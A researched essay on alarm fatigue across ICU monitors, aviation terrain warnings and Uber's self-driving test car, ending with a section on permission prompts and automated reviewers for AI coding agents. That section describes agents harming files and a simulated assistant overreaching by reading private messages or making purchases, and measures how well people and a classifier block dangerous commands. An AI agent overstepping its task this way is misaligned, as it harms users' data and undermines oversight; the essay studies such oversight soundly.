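Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm for 31 days in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital. The units treated 461 patients in that time, and their monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse caring for two patients through a 12-hour shift would hear 187 alarms from them alone, about one every four minutes.

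Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false. One patient with a faint signal produced 45% of the alarms, so the figure partly reflects an unusual case. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were correct, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored these alarms would therefore almost always be right, but would miss a life-threatening episode about once in every 300 alarms.

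### Filming nurses' responses

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is a study of 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Cameras in patients' rooms filmed them for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Non-actionable alarms therefore included both false alarms and nuisance alarms, and the mix differed between the two units in the study.

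| Alarms about the patient's condition | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| False | 24% | 61% |
| Correct but needing no action | 63% | 38% |
| Actionable | 13% | 1% |

Better sensors could remove most of the useless alarms on the ward. In intensive care they would help much less, because most of the alarms there were already correct.

The researchers then measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was with the patient. They grouped these response times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

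| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

Responses in intensive care slowed sharply as useless alarms accumulated. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The bottom row is the least certain, since it covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

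Poor information may explain some of the delay. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but the message gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse out of earshot could not tell a stopped heart from a loose sensor, and 99 in 100 alarms on the ward needed no action.

### Is alarm fatigue the cause?

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but other things could produce it. An unstable patient sets off more alarms and creates more work, so the nurse may be slow because they are busy. A restless toddler who keeps dislodging a sensor sets off many alarms too, and a nurse who knows the child is well has good reason not to hurry. Slow responses can also cause alarms, because a loose sensor keeps setting off the monitor until someone fixes it. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. But nurses may also hurry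 to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the effect of fatigue.

A larger video study from the same hospital looked at more of these factors, covering 38 nurses and 100 patients over 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives an average response time of seven minutes overall, but less than one minute for actionable alarms.

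That difference is hard to explain if nurses had simply stopped listening. Bonafide suggested that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. But the evidence comes from at most 50 alarms, and in some cases the nurse may already have known that the child was getting worse.

Nurses also responded faster if they had only one patient, had responded to that patient's alarms before, or had less than a year's experience. They were slower when family members were at the bedside, and they slowed a little with each hour of the shift. The effect of having one patient supports the workload explanation. Newer nurses may be faster because they are not yet fatigued by alarms, or because they are less sure which ones can wait. The hospital's list of factors does not include recent exposure to non-actionable alarms, the focus of the first study, so that link may be weaker than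 it first appeared.

Emergency departments show a similar split between serious and minor alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. Their model implies that 100 more alarms in an hour would delay confirmation by less than one second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most severe alarms when alarms become more frequent. But confirming an alarm only acknowledges it, and the researchers did not measure how many alarms each nurse had heard.

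These studies establish that useless alarms are very common and that some responses are dangerously slow. The useless alarms plausibly cause the slow responses, but this is unproven. The clearest test would be to randomly assign nurses to hear more or fewer alarms, and none of the studies did this.

### Deaths and the Joint Commission's response

Two widely reported deaths made alarm fatigue a public issue in the US. In the first, reported in 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

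The second patient was a 60-year-old man injured by a falling tree branch in the summer of 2010. His monitor sounded alarms as his heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, but staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. Lack of oxygen had damaged his brain, and he died several days later.

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a formal alert to the US hospitals it accredits, describes his case. The Joint Commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty of the patients died and 13 permanently lost some bodily function. A separate federal database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Most reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, so its figures cannot show how common such deaths are.

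Staff had inappropriately switched off an alarm in 36 of the 98 events. The alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, and in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be. (An event could have several causes.) Cutting the number of alarms might help prevent staff from switching them off, but it would do little about the other two problems.

In 2014 the Joint Commission made alarm safety one of its national goals for hospitals. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, now requires hospitals to identify their most important alarms and have written policies on when staff may disable them, who may change their limits, and who may set them to "off". Unlike the US standard for automatic braking, which removes the dedicated off switch, this rule keeps the switch and makes the hospital decide who may use it.

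Restricting who can change alarm limits prevents careless changes but also slows sensible ones. At the Philadelphia hospital, nurses needed a doctor's order to change a limit. But permission alone may not be enough. Nurses in the Swedish departments could change limits on their own judgement before a doctor had seen the patient, yet staff there said people rarely adapted the limits to individual patients.

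### Delays, personal limits and duplicates

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to wait longer before sounding them. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%. That estimate came from replaying old data, so it doesn't show how the longer delay would have affected patients.

How long an alarm can safely wait before sounding depends on how quickly the hazard develops. One type of alarm in the San Francisco study detects signs that the heart muscle is short of blood, which count as a medical finding only if they last at least a minute. 91% of these alarms lasted less than a minute, so a one-minute delay would remove most of them at little apparent risk. For ventricular tachycardia, a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept all 12 of the life-threatening ones. A 30-second delay would have removed even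 more, but staff would have been alerted to each cardiac arrest half a minute later.

Short alarms can be useful. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, which *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) treats as a sign that many were unwarranted. But an alarm may stop because a nurse has repositioned the baby or increased the oxygen. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* notes that monitor logs cannot distinguish these cases from alarms that stop by themselves. A hospital that set its alarm delays from logs alone could therefore silence some alarms that prompt nurses to act.

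Setting alarm limits for each patient has produced mixed results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine recent studies. In one, adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff set individual limits. Limits that suit the patient better may also catch more real problems, so a rise in alarms isn't necessarily a failure. The review also cites a pooled analysis of alarm-management programmes that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

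Removing duplicate alarms is less risky because another alarm still covers the same problem. A monitor can sound separate alarms for one fast heart rate from the electrodes, the oxygen sensor and the arterial line, and then add a rhythm alarm. It can also keep sounding an alarm for an irregular heartbeat that staff are already treating. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding that alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops.

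Hospitals can also silence alarms for conditions that need no treatment. After the study, the San Francisco hospital silenced its alarm for a slow, usually harmless heart rhythm. That alarm had sounded 4,361 times in the month, and 95% of those alarms were false. The change was sensible, but those were only about 1% of all audible alarms, so a hospital would need many such changes before its nurses noticed much difference.

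### What recent trials measured

Fewer alarms are useful only if patients do at least as well as before, but Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers rarely assessed patient outcomes directly. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found that benefits varied between studies, that combining several measures was not clearly better than using one, and that it was uncertain whether improvements would last.

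Some studies measure what nurses do. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. Even with the manual, they silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off more than half without dealing with the cause. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) compared two groups totalling 115 intensive care nurses. But they too assessed the nurses' performance and fatigue, and did not assign the groups at random.

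A randomized trial from December 2025 did measure harm to patients, but it studied mobilisation alarms, which alert staff when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* tested reducing or eliminating the alarms on wards that relied on them heavily. Reducing them was non-inferior to usual care, meaning that any increase in falls was within a margin set in advance. The result for eliminating them was uncertain. Patients on wards that eliminated the alarms reported fewer disturbances from them, but did not rate their sleep as better overall. These results may not apply to heart monitors, which warn of events that can kill within minutes.

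A London trial will test alarms from vital-sign monitors more directly. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025) describes a plan to fit 200 patients on surgical wards with wearable monitors and randomly assign them to a group with alerts or a group without. Nurses will still check everyone's vital signs every four to six hours. Because both groups wear the device, the comparison should isolate the effect of the alerts, which observational studies cannot do. But with about 100 patients in each group, the trial is probably too small to show whether the alerts prevent deaths.

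## Three accidents after a safeguard was switched off

A trial can test whether warnings prevent harm on average, while accident investigators use recordings and simulations to work out what a missing safeguard would have changed in a single disaster. In each of three well-documented accidents, a different party had decided to disable a safeguard: a regulator at Guam in 1997, a pilot at Mount Salak in Indonesia in 2012, and a company testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

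### Guam: the regulator suppresses an altitude warning

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit a hillside about three miles short of the runway at Guam in the early hours of August 6, 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes a tired captain making a difficult approach in darkness and rain. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the right angle, had been out of service for a month. Without it, pilots had to descend in steps, staying above 1,440 feet until they passed a radio beacon on the hill. The captain mentioned that limit, but about 45 seconds before the crash the aircraft descended below it, still short of the beacon. A few seconds later he asked whether the glideslope was working.

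Air traffic controllers had software for catching this kind of error, called minimum safe altitude warning. It compares an aircraft's altitude with a map of the terrain and alerts the controller, by sight and sound, if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. Guam's approach radar had it from 1990, covering a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. The FAA then developed a version that suppressed every alert within 54 miles. This left alerts active only in a ring one mile wide, far from the runway and covering less than 4% of the original area.

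FAA representatives told investigators that the setting was a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, but they could not explain why the agency had chosen one so drastic. The agency then missed several chances to reverse the setting.

| Date | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | FAA technicians develop the software that suppresses alerts |
| February 1995 | The suppression takes effect |
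| July 1995 | An FAA evaluation notes it "for information", so nobody has to act |
| April 1996 | New software arrives with the same suppression |
| April 1997 | Another FAA evaluation does not mention it |
| August 6, 1997 | Flight 801 crashes |
| August 23, 1997 | The FAA restores full coverage with adjusted settings |

The 1995 evaluation led to no action because the FAA had no established policy on operating the system, although its managers later testified that the warning was a safety-critical service.

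After the FAA restored the warning, controllers received about 18 nuisance alerts a day, or six in an eight-hour shift. These were irritating, but intensive care nurses hear many times more alarms in a shift. The FAA had suppressed the warning almost completely for two and a half years, yet it took only 17 days to find settings that controllers could work with. A new terrain map, which the FAA had been waiting for in 1995, may have made this easier by 1997, but a less drastic setting was probably available well before the crash.

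Unlike a driver who turns off a lane alert, the people who lost the protection at Guam had no say in the decision and probably did not know about it. Investigators found no notice to pilots about the suppression, and the FAA said it would not normally issue one.

### Would the alert have saved flight 801?

In a simulation after the accident, the unsuppressed software produced an alert 64 seconds before the crash, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The approach controller had already handed the flight over to the airport tower and could no longer radio the crew, so he would have had to quickly call the tower and ask its controller to warn them. He was also on another call, which went on for eight seconds after the alert would have sounded.

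The crew would still have had enough time to respond if the warning had taken 37 seconds to reach them. The aircraft would have been at about 1,100 feet, some 440 feet above the point where it hit the hill, with 27 seconds left before impact. The crew were already trying to climb away when they crashed. About nine seconds before impact, the aircraft's ground-proximity system had warned them that they were descending too fast. The first officer replied that the rate was okay, then called for the crew to abandon the landing, and the captain agreed about three seconds before impact. A warning even 20 seconds earlier might have been enough to prevent the crash.

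This argument assumes that the controller would have noticed the alert, which is uncertain. A separate radar system in the same room, used for aircraft en route, still had its altitude warning switched on. It showed a silent visual alert for flight 801 from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it. The display was directly in front of the controller, but the recorded communications show no reaction from him, and the tower had to ask him about the flight some eight minutes later. The suppressed alert would have been harder to miss because it included a sound. But had it been left on, controllers would have heard about 16,000 nuisance alerts over the period it was suppressed, at 18 a day, and he might have assumed that this was another.

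The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. It said his fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. It also said the FAA contributed to the accident by intentionally suppressing the warning and failing to manage the system. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the agency's later account of the crash, attributes the suppression to "reliability concerns", a vague term for too many nuisance warnings.

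### Mount Salak: the pilot blames the database

On May 9, 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight near Jakarta flew into Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. Air traffic control had approved the crew's request to descend to 6,000 feet and fly a right-hand circle. According to FlightGlobal, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that a long conversation unrelated to the flight distracted the crew, and that the captain, who was flying, did not keep turning. The aircraft left the circle and headed for the mountain. Claims Journal (2012) reports that the captain had been chatting with a potential buyer in the cockpit.

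The aircraft had a terrain awareness and warning system, which checks the aircraft's position against a stored database of the ground. It gave its first warning, "terrain ahead, pull up", 38 seconds before impact, followed by six "avoid terrain" alerts. *SU95, manoeuvring near Jakarta Indonesia, 2012* reports that these warnings came within 18 seconds. The captain then switched the system off because he assumed the database was wrong. Investigators found that the system had been working properly.

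A simulation showed that the crew could have avoided the crash by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning. If the captain switched the system off about 18 seconds after that warning, he had roughly six seconds left to save the aircraft.

The safeguard had therefore already done most of what it could do. Leaving it on would have helped only if further warnings had changed the captain's mind in those six seconds. If he had left the system on but ignored all seven warnings, the aircraft would still have hit the mountain. His decisive mistake was dismissing the warnings, and switching off the system mainly removed the last prompt to reconsider.

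His explanation was possible, since a database error can cause a false warning. But even a warning that was probably false was worth heeding here, because climbing for half a minute would have been a minor inconvenience and he could have checked the database afterwards.

US guidance requires pilots to take a deliberate action to silence an alert. This protects against silencing it by reflex, but it doesn't stop a pilot who has thought about the alert and wrongly decided to silence it. A safer design might let the crew silence a terrain warning only after they have climbed above the highest ground nearby, with an exception for landing at an airport missing from the database.

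Business Recorder reported that investigators had blamed pilot error, which is accurate but incomplete. *Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013) lists the crew's unfamiliarity with the terrain, their conversation and their disregard of the warnings among the contributing factors in the official report. The Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article, adds that controllers in the area had no official minimum altitudes for directing aircraft and no minimum safe altitude warning, the kind of alert that the FAA had suppressed at Guam. According to Code7700's *Case Study Sukhoi RRJ 95B*, the wreckage lay on a ridge at about 6,000 feet, roughly the altitude that air traffic control had approved.

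### Tempe: two braking systems, two reasons

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving software. The software was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

KPBS (2019) reported that the car's "braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision". This description combines two systems, either of which might have braked for Herzberg but failed to, for different reasons.

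**Volvo's automatic braking was inactive.** Volvo built the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked when a person was driving but turned off automatically whenever Uber's software took over. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two technical reasons. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, so they were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The report does not cite fear of false alarms as a reason. Turning the features off did not break any federal safety standard, because neither was required.

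**Uber's own software delayed its response.** When it detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern was understandable, since another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them.

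The one-second delay was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

### The last six seconds

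The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the operator did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
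| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognises an emergency, and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 mph | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
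| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it identified the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

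### What each system could have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its own safety systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

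These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It also rated the system to avoid or soften pedestrian collisions only up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car. Volvo rated it to reduce speed by at most 28 mph, which would have left the car moving at about 15 mph rather than under 10. But when Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly. Volvo's systems would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

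Removing Uber's one-second delay would have made much less difference by itself. When the software detected the emergency, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Without the delay, it would have sounded the alert and begun its gradual slowdown only a second earlier.

Suppose that Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash. The software's limits let deceleration increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the reduction in speed over the last 1.2 seconds would have been about

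$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ metres per second, or } 8 \text{ mph}$$

The car was already slowing for a turn, so it would probably have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The lower speed might have improved her chances of survival, but the time lost to poor classification mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the software would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

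The company resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with Volvo's systems on. It had changed the frequency of its own radar and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. That result comes from a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph, so it does not prove that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph in Tempe. But the changes show that the company could have solved the conflict between the two systems, which was its reason for turning Volvo's off.

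### The Uber operator's task

Uber relied on its operators to handle whatever the software could not. Operators had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another kept the record. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that the new tablet had made recording simple enough and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do, including a task that meant looking away from the road.

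On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, 23 minutes earlier. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity.

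The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The operator had about one second after she looked up. (Prosecutors later charged her over the death.)

The investigators also treated her inattention as a predictable result of the job. They called it a typical effect of automation complacency, which means poor monitoring of an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. The NTSB wrote that humans in general are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. The better the system works, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

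Uber's design therefore depended on the operator being alert and ready to take over whenever the software waited for a second or did not brake hard. The job made that unlikely, because the operator spent hours watching a car that usually drove itself without trouble. The operator also received no signal when the software first detected an emergency.

### Uber's supervision

Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera in each car that would show if they did. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The company knew that phone use was a recurring problem, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

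The company also had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety management as well, despite having no experience in it.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It then lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture. It also cites Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

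The NTSB did not mention Volvo's braking or the one-second delay in the statement. In the report's separate findings, it said that turning off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection, and that testing was riskier because the software did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It did not mention the delay in those findings. In its analysis, it accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in an experimental system that makes errors, but it considered the delay a threat to safety, particularly when combined with the lack of hard braking.

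After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. But the camera system adds another warning, which will work only if operators and supervisors keep paying attention to it.

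### What a single accident can prove

These investigations show that disabling a safeguard can remove protection just when someone needs it. They also document the reasons for each decision in more detail than a survey or software log usually can. The Guam and Tempe investigations show that each organisation could have fixed the underlying technical problem and kept the safeguard.

But these accidents cannot show how often disabling a safeguard leads to harm, because investigators study the cases that ended in disaster. If a pilot silences a terrain warning that is false, the flight lands normally and there is no accident to investigate. Any benefits of suppression are just as hard to observe. Fewer nuisance alerts may have helped Guam's controllers keep other aircraft apart, and Uber's delay may have prevented some rear-end crashes.

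In 2015, a Trigana Air turboprop flew into a mountain in the Indonesian province of Papua, killing all 54 people on board. FlightGlobal reports that investigators named the absence of terrain alerts as one of two direct contributory factors. The crash is further evidence that missing warnings can be fatal, but more examples like it would not show how many flights take place without terrain alerts.

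Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles on an 11.2-mile loop. Even over that distance, one death is too few to estimate a risk from, and there was no matching set of trips with Volvo's braking switched on. To measure the harm from switching off a safeguard, researchers would need to know how often it is off and compare outcomes with those on similar trips with it on.

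## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Like Uber's test operator, a programmer who uses an AI coding agent has to catch the occasional serious mistake of a machine that usually works. Unlike a moving car, the agent can wait for an answer. Its software can also record every request for approval and every reply, so the companies that sell these agents have counts that accident investigators lack.

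### What a coding agent does and when it asks

The programmer types a request, such as "fix the failing test". The agent, a language model connected to software tools, reads files, edits them, runs the test and repeats these steps until the test passes or the agent stops without fixing it. It does much of this through the shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands. Shell commands can also delete files, install software or send data to another machine, and these effects may leave no trace in the finished code.

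Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, at first asked permission for every file change and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In what Anthropic now calls manual mode, the agent can read files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

A programmer can read a permission prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. Most prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains to run.

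### How users reduce the prompts

Claude Code offers several ways to cut down the asking, most of which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes.

| Option | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Allow-rule | Commands that match a pattern the user has set |
| "Don't ask again" | Later commands like the one just approved |
| Accept-edits mode | File edits and common file commands in the working folder |
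| Auto mode | Whatever an automated reviewer lets through |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything, with no review |

An allow-rule can be narrow or very broad. A rule for the command that runs a project's tests permits little else, but a rule for every command that begins with "python" lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write and run its own Python programs.

Many users have written broad allow-rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools, which are nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one under the first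 reading, and about half did under the second.

62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, so nobody was reviewing individual actions from the start.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users of the company's agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Like accident investigations, these reports cover only cases where harm occurred, so they can't show how often such settings lead to harm.

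### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate is weak evidence of it because most of the actions are harmless. If 1 action in 200 were dangerous, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.5%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher rate than Claude Code users, and fatigue can't be the reason.

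Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. This suggests that users read plans more closely, but they may reject a plan for reasons other than safety. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes, and a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. Plans are also written in prose, which users can compare with their intentions more easily than a line of code.

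Neither rate measures how many dangerous commands users let through. To find that out, a researcher has to show people a command known to be dangerous and record what they do.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 professional testers would approve a dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study and were being evaluated, not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, which took place in a purpose-built test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

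The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, a language model that reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked, so the testers and the classifier both blocked 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
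|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and a person who reviews prompts the way these testers did would add very little to the classifier.

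Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones they were. It also does not report how often the classifier would have blocked the safe commands in these sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on this test, so interpreting the result requires a false-alarm rate from elsewhere.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

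Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. The drop may also partly reflect which testers had reached 50 prompts, since those who clicked quickly would have got there sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

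Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands when they had barely started. Fewer prompts or more breaks might have kept them rejecting about 17%, which is still very poor. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking through from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

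That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were presumably keen to finish. A developer whose agent proposes to delete a live database has much more reason to look. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also designed the test and sells the product that did well in it. Still, the gap is large. If real developers blocked such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would block 54% of them, well short of 89%.

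People performed much better in an independent experiment under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions and blocked the rest.

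Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so they had good reason to keep reading. A developer may see hundreds of harmless commands for each dangerous one. Yan's unwanted actions were also milder than Anthropic's. For example, 88% of this group approved an unrequested phone call to the airport. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the unwanted actions. The studies are too different to combine their results, but they suggest that the quality of human approval depends a great deal on how readable the prompts are and how often they deserve a refusal.

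Yan also asked another group of 35 to set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions that the system referred to them, a higher share than among people who were asked about every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, but the reason is uncertain because Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had finished, and each person saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them.

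### What developers say about their own habits

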